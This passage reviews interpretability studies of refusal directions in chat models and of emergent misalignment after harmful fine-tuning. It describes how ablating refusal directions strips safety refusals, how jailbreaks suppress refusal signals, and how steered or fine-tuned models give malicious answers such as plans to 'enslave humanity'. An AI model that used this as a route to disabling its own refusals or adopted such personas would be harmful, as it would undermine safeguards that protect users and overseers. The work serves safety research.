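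Most of the latents Prakash and colleagues found were inactive on at least some of the prompts for which they seemed to matter (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma). When the inactive latents were left out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which it worked fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive latent should have no effect. They infer that the inactive latents become active when the others are suppressed, and help preserve refusal.

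It's less clear that these latents are backup detectors of harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on the system's own tokens after the team ablated the active latents, nearly all of them on the marker that opens every text. A token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so the activation at the opening marker contains no information about the request. Latents that switch on there may reflect a general disturbance from the ablation, which later tokens pick up.

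The evidence that these latents can cause refusal is better in Gemma than in Llama. Artificially raising them on the opening marker made Gemma call meditation harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it. In Llama, the same intervention mostly produced garbled text containing the word "no".

If some refusal directions are real backups, representational independence would misclassify them. Ablating the main direction makes a backup stronger, so the pair doesn't meet the definition of independence, even though the backup may be a second route to refusal. Backups would also make ablating one direction at a time misleading, because each ablation alone might have little effect. A single signal with a threshold could produce the same pattern in the model's answers, but the activations would differ. After the first ablation, the second direction should grow stronger if it is a backup, but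 not if it only carries another share of the same signal.

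## Do different kinds of refusal have different directions?

Chat models may refuse a request because it is dangerous, but also because it leaves out a detail they need, asks a text-only model for a drawing, or asks about the model's childhood. The refusal experiments so far mostly used dangerous requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and tested whether those directions affect the model differently.

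### Eleven refusal directions

The prompts came from four public collections. Seven of the 11 sets concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. The other four contain incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, requests for things the model cannot do (such as transcribing audio), and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person.

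For each set, Joad and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations, just before the model's reply, between 32 prompts that it refused and 32 harmless prompts that it answered. The name of the "over-refusal" set is misleading. The set comes from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous and unsafe requests that resemble them. Its direction contrasts the unsafe prompts with the harmless ones, so it is another direction for refusing harmful requests, not for refusing harmless requests by mistake.

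In Gemma 2 9B, different samples from the same set gave directions with an average cosine above 0.95, so 32 prompts were enough for a stable estimate. Directions from different sets were much less similar, with a median cosine of 0.57 across the 55 pairs. The over-refusal and incomplete-request directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.06. The directions formed two clusters, one from the seven safety sets and one from the other four. The average cosine was 0.71 within the safety cluster, 0.64 within the other cluster, and 0.42 between the two.

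A cosine of about 0.5 between two refusal directions does not by itself show that the two kinds of refusal have something in common, because the method alone can produce it. Ten of the 11 sets used harmless prompts from the same collection. Suppose the average activations on two kinds of refused prompt and on the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Both directions start at the harmless average and are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal are unrelated.

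The directions could also reflect the prompts' subjects. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of each prompt. Each of the 11 sets covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all of them, so subject matter alone is unlikely to explain the clusters.

### Do the directions all do the same thing?

Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. They chose the prompts so that the model refused half of each group without steering. They then added each direction to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B-Chat.

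At the strengths used in Joad and colleagues' main comparison, nearly every direction made the models refuse almost everything. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% for both harmful and harmless prompts. They conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. The incomplete-request direction was an exception in the other two models. In Llama, it raised refusal to only 65% for harmful prompts and 70% for harmless ones. In Qwen, the rates were 50% and 47%, close to those without steering. The direction did affect Qwen, because in another test the steered model stopped refusing 60% of the harmful prompts it normally refused.

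The main comparison is weak evidence about whether the directions differ, because any vector strong enough to make a model refuse everything gets the same score. Lower strengths are more informative. The next table shows how often Gemma refused harmless prompts at three strengths, for the crime direction and the four directions outside the safety cluster. The last two columns test the one-readout model, using the crime direction as a stand-in for the readout direction **d**. The crime direction reached 66% refusal at strength 30, so under this model a direction whose cosine with it is *c* should need a strength of 30/*c* to reach the same rate.

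| Direction | Cosine with crime direction | Refusal at 30 | At 60 | At 100 | Predicted strength for 66% | Interpolated strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 1 | 66% | 100% | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| No determinate answer | 0.57 | 40% | 71% | 90% | 52 | 55 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 | 38% | 69% | 96% | 63 | 57 |
| Humanizing | 0.41 | 38% | 66% | 97% | 73 | 60 |
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 38% | 47% | 88% | 75 | 79 |

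The predictions are surprisingly good for such a crude stand-in. They suggest the non-safety directions may cause refusal largely through the component they share with the safety directions. The crime direction can't be exactly the readout direction, though, because then no other direction could work at a lower strength, and the direction for unqualified advice reached 66% at a strength of about 24.

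These measurements have an unexplained inconsistency. Without steering, Gemma should refuse 50% of the harmless prompts, but at the lowest strength, 10, it refused only 20% to 29% of them with every direction. Steering toward refusal should not lower the refusal rate, so these measurements probably come from a different set of prompts than the 50% figure. The directions can still be compared if they were all tested on the same set. But Gemma already refused at least 89% of the harmful prompts at strength 10, so the results show almost nothing about how the directions differ on harmful prompts.

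#### Different ways of saying no

The directions differed more clearly in how they made the model refuse. When Gemma was steered with the humanizing direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. With the incomplete-request direction, it said it couldn't understand the question.

A language model classified the reasons given in 25 steered responses per direction. In Gemma, the humanizing direction and the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities always produced refusals that cited the model's limitations, while most of the safety directions produced refusals about harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in other models. In Llama and Qwen, the most common reason given with the humanizing direction was safety.

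Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the subject but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. This is good evidence that the direction affects the reason for refusing and not just the subject. The directions from the other five rewrites changed the count by −3 to +7. These small changes are hard to interpret because they were measured against the unsteered model rather than the original direction.

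### What happens when the directions are ablated?

The directions looked less alike under ablation. Joad and colleagues ablated each one and measured how many refusals it reversed across prompts from all 11 sets. They report that most of the directions drawn from a single set did poorly, while a "mixed" direction, drawn evenly from all the sets, reversed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. They take this as a sign of a shared refusal core.

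However, the detailed results in the appendix show that those three figures don't come from an even mix:

| Source of the refused prompts | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set at a time (range over 11 sets) | 0.9–91.8% | 14.1–39.8% | 0–14.1% |
| Even mix of all sets, average of 5 samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Even mix, best sample | 63.8% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Filtered mix, average of 5 samples | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |
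| Filtered mix, best sample | 63.4% | **69.5%** | **81.1%** |
| Selected prompts from WildGuardMix only | **87.1%** | 60.5% | 75.8% |

The filtered mix contained only short questions that the model had refused briefly and clearly. The figures for Llama and Gemma come from this mix, using the best of five samples. The figure for Qwen isn't from a mixed direction, because it comes only from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with safety labels.

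The choice of prompts therefore seems to matter at least as much as the mixing. Evenly mixed sets did better on average than most of the single sets, but in Qwen their results ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which 33 refused prompts the sample included. The over-refusal direction, which came from a single set, also transferred very well in Qwen, reversing 91.8% of refusals according to the appendix, or 73.5% according to the summary.

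The Llama figures may be inflated too. According to the appendix, Llama's test used 256 prompts that a Qwen model had refused, but Llama itself apparently refused only 203 of them. If so, about a fifth of the prompts would count as reversed refusals without any ablation, and most of the single-set directions score no higher than that.

#### The puzzle in Gemma

Gemma's results for single sets are hard to believe. Ablating the direction from the WildGuardMix set reversed only 1.8% of refusals. But in a separate experiment, ablating a "safety-derived" direction cut Gemma's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 100% to at most 15% in each of the seven safety sets. In the other four sets, the rate after ablation was 34% to 45%.

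The direction in that experiment may be the one from selected WildGuardMix prompts, which reversed 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals in the detailed results. The results would still be hard to explain, because both directions came from 32 refused and 32 answered prompts in the same collection, and repeated samples from that collection gave directions with an average cosine of 0.98. Directions this similar should not reverse such different shares of refusals (1.8% and 75.8%). A different layer or token position, or a mistake, could explain the gap. The 1.8% figure also conflicts with Wollschläger and colleagues' result that ablating a difference in means suppressed most refusals in Gemma 2 2B. It is therefore weak evidence that Gemma's refusal directions fail to transfer.

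The difference between kinds of refusal is more credible. The selected WildGuardMix direction reversed 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals but only 25% of its other refusals, so Gemma seems to depend on something besides this direction when it declines unclear or impossible requests. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92.4% and 75.7%).

### A shared core of features?

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to try to explain how such different directions could have similar effects. They looked for latents that were active more often on refused prompts than on answered ones. They propose that all 11 kinds of refusal share a core set of latents, while other latents are specific to particular subjects or styles. Each direction would then be a different mixture of shared and specific latents. Adding any of these directions would activate enough of the shared latents to cause refusal, and the specific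 latents would determine the wording.

The idea is plausible and is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that different steering vectors use overlapping circuits, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

For each set, Joad and colleagues ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 latents at each of three layers and kept the top 1,000. They report that about 890 latents at layer 20 appear in all 11 lists. But in their pairwise comparisons, two lists share only 767, so at most 767 can appear in all 11. Both numbers are far above the 61 that two random lists would share on average.

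Random lists may be the wrong comparison, though. Few latents are active at once, and the study measured only one token per prompt, so fewer than 1,000 latents may have been more active on refused prompts. If so, latents with no difference in activity would fill the remaining places in each list, and they could easily be the same in every list. Lists for a contrast unrelated to refusal would show how much of the overlap comes from these latents.

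Joad and colleagues also rebuilt each direction from its set's top latents, and the rebuilt directions had cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. This shows that a small number of latents can reproduce each direction, but not that different sets share latents. Two directions with no latents in common could both have cosines of 0.97, because each is rebuilt from latents selected for its own set. A better test of sharing would be to rebuild the humanizing direction from the crime set's latents.

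Steering with the latents themselves gave mixed support. Averaging the vectors of each set's top ten latents produced a direction that raised refusal in Gemma for all 11 sets. In Llama, steering with the crime latents made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, so they don't seem to control refusal in the same way.

Ablating the core and the tail separately would be a more direct test. If the account is right, removing the core should weaken all kinds of refusal, and removing a set's tail should change only the wording. Backup features could complicate the core ablation by preserving some refusals.

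### Harmfulness and refusal

Some of the differences between the 11 directions may not concern refusal, because contrasting harmful with harmless prompts mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two by measuring activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. They had noticed that models refuse much less when the formatting tokens are missing, which suggests that the decision whether to refuse often forms at those tokens.

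Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the last formatting token. Activations at the instruction token clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of the response. Those at the formatting token clustered by whether the model went on to refuse, so harmful prompts that it answered were close to harmless prompts that it answered.

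Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

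The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just a push toward refusing, since it's not obvious why such a push would produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret because refusals also typically begin with "No". A reader raised this in the comments on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may simply make the model produce refusal words, which could keep the answer at "No" however harmful the model judges the prompt to be. Asking whether the prompt is *safe* would help, because then "No" would mean that it is harmful.

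Other findings support the distinction. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal mostly intact, and training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. A detector based on this signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) builds on this distinction with a training method that ties the two directions together, so that a model is more likely to refuse what it represents as harmful.

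Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. The directions for the 11 sets contain both harmfulness and refusal signals, so they could differ because the model represents different problems with the requests, even if the decision to refuse is the same across sets.

In a side experiment, Joad and colleagues computed a direction from harmless prompts only, contrasting those the model refused with those it answered. This direction had a cosine of just 0.10 with the usual one, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. This also suggests that the usual direction in Gemma contains much more about harm than about refusing.

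This does not fit easily with Zhao and colleagues' clusters. Joad and colleagues measured activations at the next-to-last formatting token, where the decision to refuse should dominate and the two directions should be similar. Perhaps Gemma organizes this information differently, or that token carries a different mixture of information from the last one. Harmless prompts may also trigger different kinds of refusal.

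### Refusals that depend on the trigger

When Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change in activations in the first ten layers. The number of important directions peaked around layer 20.

One of the smaller directions at layer 14 responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the answer cheerfully. This combination is typical of PAIR, an automated method for writing jailbreaks. With this direction removed, the trained model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other jailbreaks. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned in training.

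This is some of the clearest evidence that a direction can matter for one kind of refusal and not for others. But the direction probably represents a reason to refuse rather than a separate way of refusing, since Pan and colleagues' attributions suggest that it contributes to the dominant direction. Their appendix also describes training the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, not to write refusals, so the experiment may reveal more about how a model recognizes jailbreaks than about how it refuses them.

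#### How many dimensions does each kind need?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares safety refusals with refusals in general contexts, such as when a prompt instructs the model to decline everything. It defines a behavior's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce the behavior when added and suppress it when ablated. Further directions should add little. The paper tests one, two, three and five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

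One direction was enough to control safety refusals, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues, but more than one direction worked. In Qwen, all three methods of extracting a direction gave reliable control. In Llama, all but principal component analysis did. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean of the differences before measuring variation, so it can miss the difference in means altogether.

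Steering vectors for other behaviors can accidentally make a model less safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reduces this damage by removing the vectors' component along a refusal direction. Removing one dimension worked best, while removing four or eight also took away some of the intended effect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a vector's alignment with a single refusal direction predicted its effect on safety in most models. Removing the component along that direction didn't undo all the damage, so one dimension may not capture everything that affects safety.

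Ablating even five directions was not enough to remove general refusals. It hardly reduced them in Llama, and it made Qwen's responses less coherent. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

The two kinds of direction came from different data, however, which could explain the contrast. For safety, Wang and colleagues compared activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had replied. For general refusal, they compared activations at the end of complete responses, some refusing and some helpful. A direction that distinguishes finished refusals from finished answers is not necessarily involved in the decision to refuse. Computing the general directions at the end of the prompt, with and without the instruction to decline, would make the comparison fairer.

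Another of their results doesn't depend on the general directions. Ablating the safety directions stopped refusals of harmful requests but had little effect when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. They ablated the directions in the middle third of the network, so if both kinds of refusal depended on the same signal there, both should have weakened. An instruction to refuse therefore seems to work by a different route in those layers, although the two routes could meet in later ones.

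## Is there one misalignment direction or several?

Emergent misalignment takes many more forms than refusal, where the different directions at least have a recognizable behavior in common. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other teams have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 training datasets reported to cause it.

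If all of this training strengthened a single direction, developers could monitor that direction for early signs of misalignment, or ablate it. If there are several directions, a monitor built from one kind of bad training data could miss the other directions.

### Four vectors from four pieces of code

*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (Dunefsky, 2025) produced the effect in Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct without changing the model's weights. The prompt was a request for a Python web server, followed by the first lines of an ordinary answer. Dunefsky used gradient descent to train four steering vectors, each to make the model more likely to continue with a different harmful snippet. One snippet deleted every file on the server, another sent its list of user accounts to a visitor, a third let a visitor run commands on it, and the fourth opened a reverse shell, a connection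 through which an attacker could control the server.

Each vector came from a single example, yet all four made the model more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The code vectors alone often made the model refuse, so Dunefsky added a separate vector that suppresses refusal. In 100 answers about what the model would do as ruler of the world, words beginning with "surveil" appeared in 2, 27, 18 and 10 answers with the four code vectors, and in none with the anti-refusal vector alone. Some other changes did come from the anti-refusal vector. For example, it produced the word "nurturing" 26 times on its own in answers about gender roles.

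The cosines between the four code vectors ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. Dunefsky also trained a vector to make the model answer "Killing all humans" when asked for a fun way to pass the time. Its cosines with the code vectors were only 0.080 to 0.115.

If the search had found the same feature four times, the cosines should have been close to 1. The median for the code vectors is 0.272, which corresponds to an angle of 74 degrees. But random vectors in this model's 5,120 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.014. The code vectors' median is about 19 times as large, and even the smallest cosine with the hostile-sentence vector is nearly six times as large.

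A shared component could explain why the vectors are so different and yet much more similar than chance would predict. Suppose that each code vector, scaled to length 1, is

**v**ᵢ = *a***d** + √(1 − *a*²)**e**ᵢ

where **d** is a shared direction of length 1, and **e**₁ to **e**₄ are vectors of length 1 that are orthogonal to **d** and to each other. The cosine between any two code vectors is then *a*². Setting this to 0.272 gives *a* = 0.52, so all four could have a cosine of about 0.52 with one common direction. If the hostile-sentence vector overlapped with them only through **d**, its cosine with **d** would be 0.095/0.52, or about 0.18.

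This doesn't show what **d** represents. All four code vectors came from the same programming task, so their shared component could have more to do with web servers than with misalignment. The much lower cosines with the hostile-sentence vector suggest this is at least partly true. Training more vectors on harmless snippets for the same task would show how much of the similarity comes from the task.

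### One vector, two behaviors

The effect of the reverse-shell vector also depended on its strength. At low strength, most answers about ruling the world were harmless. As the strength rose, more of them described acts such as suppressing dissent. At higher strengths, the model wrote code, talked about hacking and kept using the word "flag", probably because many cybersecurity exercises are games of "capture the flag". Dunefsky counted words related to each behavior and found that general misalignment mostly appeared at lower strengths, while code and hacking mostly appeared at higher ones.

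Dunefsky's explanation, described in the post as extremely speculative, is that the model produces an answer that fits both the vector and the question as far as possible. On this account, at low strength, the only part of the vector that makes sense in an answer about ruling the world is the general idea of behaving badly. At high strength, the vector overrides the question.

Scaling a vector multiplies all its components by the same factor, so the switch from one behavior to the other must come from how the later layers respond. This switch also makes the vector hard to label, because the same direction could count as a misalignment direction at one strength and a hacking direction at another.

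Other researchers extracted steering vectors from versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned at a single layer. Steering with these vectors partly reproduced the misalignment, but steering strongly enough to match the fine-tuned models made the text less coherent than theirs. A vector at one layer may therefore capture only part of what fine-tuning changes.

### Do mixtures of the vectors still work?

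In the comments on Dunefsky's post, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment asked what happens when you average the vectors. The commenter wanted to know whether the vectors are scattered in some incomprehensible way or lie in something like a convex set, which contains every weighted average of its members. (A concept cone is one example.) A convex set would be good news because it would make the many possible vectors easier to describe.

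Dunefsky expected averages to work, then tried the average of the harmful-code vectors and skimmed some of the answers, which still looked misaligned. One answer, a plan for ruling the world, included "Conquer space" and "Enslave humanity".

This fits a convex set, but it tests only one point in the set. The shared-component model also predicts it. Averaging four unit vectors leaves their component along **d** at 0.52, while the total length falls to √((1 + 3 × 0.272)/4), or 0.67. The average would have a cosine of 0.77 with **d**, so it would be closer to the shared direction than any of the originals. Testing mixtures with very unequal weights, and mixtures that include the hostile-sentence vector, would be more informative.

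### Does the training data determine the direction?

A more direct comparison is to fine-tune copies of one model on different harmful datasets, subtract the mean activation on aligned answers from the mean activation on misaligned answers in each copy, and compare the resulting directions. Earlier work found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between these directions, which suggested that different datasets lead to the same direction.

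*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested whether the earlier result holds for a wider range of data. The earlier datasets contained only requests for advice. Li and colleagues added insecure code and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversations as programming tasks with the same content.

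| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

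The format of the data seems to matter more than its subject. Bad medical advice and a taste for bad music gave similar directions when both were written as conversations. Rewriting the aesthetic preferences as code removed the similarity.

Some of the low cosines could come from noise, because a model that rarely gives misaligned answers provides few examples to average. But Li and colleagues also found an effect that noise doesn't easily explain. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

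The code direction therefore can't be a general misalignment direction that the two models share. It is less clear why ablating it made misalignment worse. If ordinary activations have a large component along the code direction, removing that component could noticeably raise a misalignment readout, even with a cosine of only −0.04 between the two directions. Replacing the component with its average on ordinary prompts, instead of removing it, would show whether the increase is a side effect of the method.

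Li and colleagues propose instead that in emergent misalignment, harmful behavior spreads to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. Using the model before fine-tuning, they measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the average training prompt. More distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This correlation is strong, but it is for groups of up to 20 prompts and for the layer where it was strongest. The finding suggests that the misalignment is less general than its name implies, and that different datasets could affect different regions of activation space.

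#### Narrower habits and other groupings

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found nearly orthogonal misalignment directions for gender equality, privacy and physical safety. They conclude that training on their datasets doesn't produce a single "evilness" vector. But these models learned from acceptable examples and applied what they learned in the wrong context. For example, a model trained to recommend keeping research data might also recommend keeping app users' sensitive data.

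Training on the privacy examples raised the rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, depending on the model. On the usual questions for emergent misalignment, no trained model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. The three directions therefore seem to represent three narrow habits, and there was little reason to expect them to be similar. Bakman and colleagues distinguish this effect from emergent misalignment, so their result provides little evidence about whether broadly misaligned models share a direction.

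A draft comparison of six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B bears more directly on this question. The vectors from two medical models, trained by different groups, had a cosine similarity of 0.853. The similarity was 0.746 between the financial and sports vectors, but only 0.412 between the vectors from a model trained to swear and one trained on malicious answers. The medical vectors had similarities of about −0.2 with the vector from the model trained to swear.

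The similarity of the two medical vectors is good evidence that the training data can determine the direction fairly reliably. The draft's interpretation of the differences is less reliable because it contradicts itself. The introduction describes a dominant shared component that accounts for 60% to 80% of the similarity structure, but the results and conclusion reject a shared core. The negative cosines don't rule out a shared readout, because two vectors with a cosine of −0.2 can each have a cosine of up to 0.63 with a third direction, and both could act through it.

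The vectors also transferred unevenly. The profanity and malicious vectors were 57% to 64% effective on the models trained on bad advice, but vectors from those models were only 12% to 15% effective on the profanity and malicious models. Cosine similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever order the two vectors are compared in. Some of the models may be easier to steer. The vectors came from contrasting harmful prompts with neutral ones, so they may partly reflect how each model represents harmful requests rather than what makes it misbehave.

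### What do misaligned models have in common?

Misaligned models could use the same parts of the network even if their misalignment directions differ. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and computed a misalignment direction for each.

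They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 toward the misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads before that layer, three were among the five with the largest effect in all three models. Three random lists of five would almost never have a head in common. However, some heads may carry the effects of almost any fine-tuning, so a ranking from a model trained on good advice would be a better comparison than random lists.

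The heads also affected the models' behavior. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model while it wrote its answers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

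Another test moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, the transplanted outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore do fairly similar things in the three models.

This is good evidence of a partly shared mechanism, but only for models trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for two of these three datasets, so the two studies are compatible. The test used only nine prompts. All three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model, and this may have made the models look more alike than they are.

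#### Structure that exists before the harmful training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for common structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as cautious. Because only the description differed, the change in activations reflected that description. Nadaf summarized these changes with four dimensions for each of four domains, including code.

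The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Random subspaces are a weak baseline, because the same kind of contrast would probably produce some overlap in any set of domains. Contrasts in writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more (0.801).

The interventions are better evidence. Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data, so it may have blocked all of the harmful learning, not just its spread to other topics.

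Nadaf also found that models trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with a baseline of 0.11. This agrees with the high cosines for advice data in the other studies.

#### Why training might favor one direction

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (ICLR 2026) offers an explanation for this convergence. A model can learn to give bad medical advice by becoming generally misaligned or by learning only the narrow task. The paper finds a linear representation of each solution. Ordinary fine-tuning leads to the general solution unless a KL-divergence penalty is added, which makes the model learn the narrow one.

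The general solution fits the training data better, is more robust to small disturbances, and has more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data. Training may settle on it because it is easier to find and more stable.

This strengthens the case for a shared direction but weakens the claim that it is the only one. If several training runs converge on the same direction, training must tend to lead there, but the model could still contain other directions that produce the same behavior. Dunefsky's method optimized a vector on one example instead of adjusting the weights on thousands, so it need not find the same direction.

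### Can misalignment be shared and have several parts?

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports both common and distinct features in GPT-4o. The OpenAI team trained versions of the model on incorrect advice in eight domains and on insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to find which latents became more active after this training. They steered with the 1,000 that had increased most, then studied the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

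The strongest latent, "toxic persona", activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison, including those trained on code. This is some of the best evidence that misaligned models share a feature even when their training data isn't advice.

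But several of the other latents concerned sarcasm or satire, and they had different effects. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. The ten latents' directions were more similar to each other than random directions are, but they were not equivalent. Models trained on different data activated different combinations of the latents, and the model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive combination.

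Wang and colleagues ranked latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models, which favors latents that the models share. However, they report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant latents.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some latents also become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can make the models behave well again. Suppressing many of these latents in the original model had only limited success in making it misaligned. A search for directions that cause misalignment would therefore miss some of the directions that can prevent it.

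The models also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets, then had it choose whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI resembled it more. After training on financial, medical or sports advice, it nearly always chose the misaligned one. After training on insecure code, legal advice or security advice, it always chose the aligned one, although it also gave many harmful answers. The split is therefore not simply between advice and code.

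Classifiers trained to detect harmful behavior in one of these models nevertheless worked well on the others. Within each model, the direction for harmful behavior was nearly orthogonal to the direction for the model's self-assessment. The models may therefore share a signal for harmful behavior but differ in whether it is linked to how they describe themselves. Weckauff and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and a classifier's success doesn't show that the signal controls behavior.

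#### How many dimensions does one vector need?

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derives steering vectors from the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompts. When steered with vectors from insecure-code training, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 23% of the requests on one safety benchmark and 35% on another, while the unsteered model gave none.

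Cao and colleagues then projected the vectors onto subspaces of increasing dimension. The effect grew quickly up to about four dimensions and leveled off at ten. They conclude that the harmful part of the vectors is approximately low-rank, meaning it lies mostly in a few dimensions.

The result shows that most of the effective part of the vector lies in a small subspace. It doesn't show that there are ten misalignment directions, because projecting one vector onto a subspace gives one vector, however many dimensions the subspace has. It also doesn't test whether other directions in that subspace work. The vectors could score well by suppressing refusal, since the benchmarks consist of harmful requests that the original model normally refuses. Emergent misalignment normally refers to harmful answers to open-ended questions, which a model may give even if it still refuses direct requests for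 harm.

### Do the studies disagree?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different things. The high similarities mostly involve models trained on bad advice, while the lowest involve code, profanity or the narrow habits that Bakman and colleagues studied. But Li and colleagues found cosines of 0.77 and −0.04 in the same base model with the same method, so differences between models or methods can't explain all of the disagreement. The training data affects the direction, and the evidence is against a single misalignment direction that a difference in means will recover from any dataset.

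Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors, obtained with different methods, worked through largely the same connections despite cosine similarities as low as 0.10. Dunefsky's code vectors are more similar to each other than that, so their differences are weak evidence for separate mechanisms.

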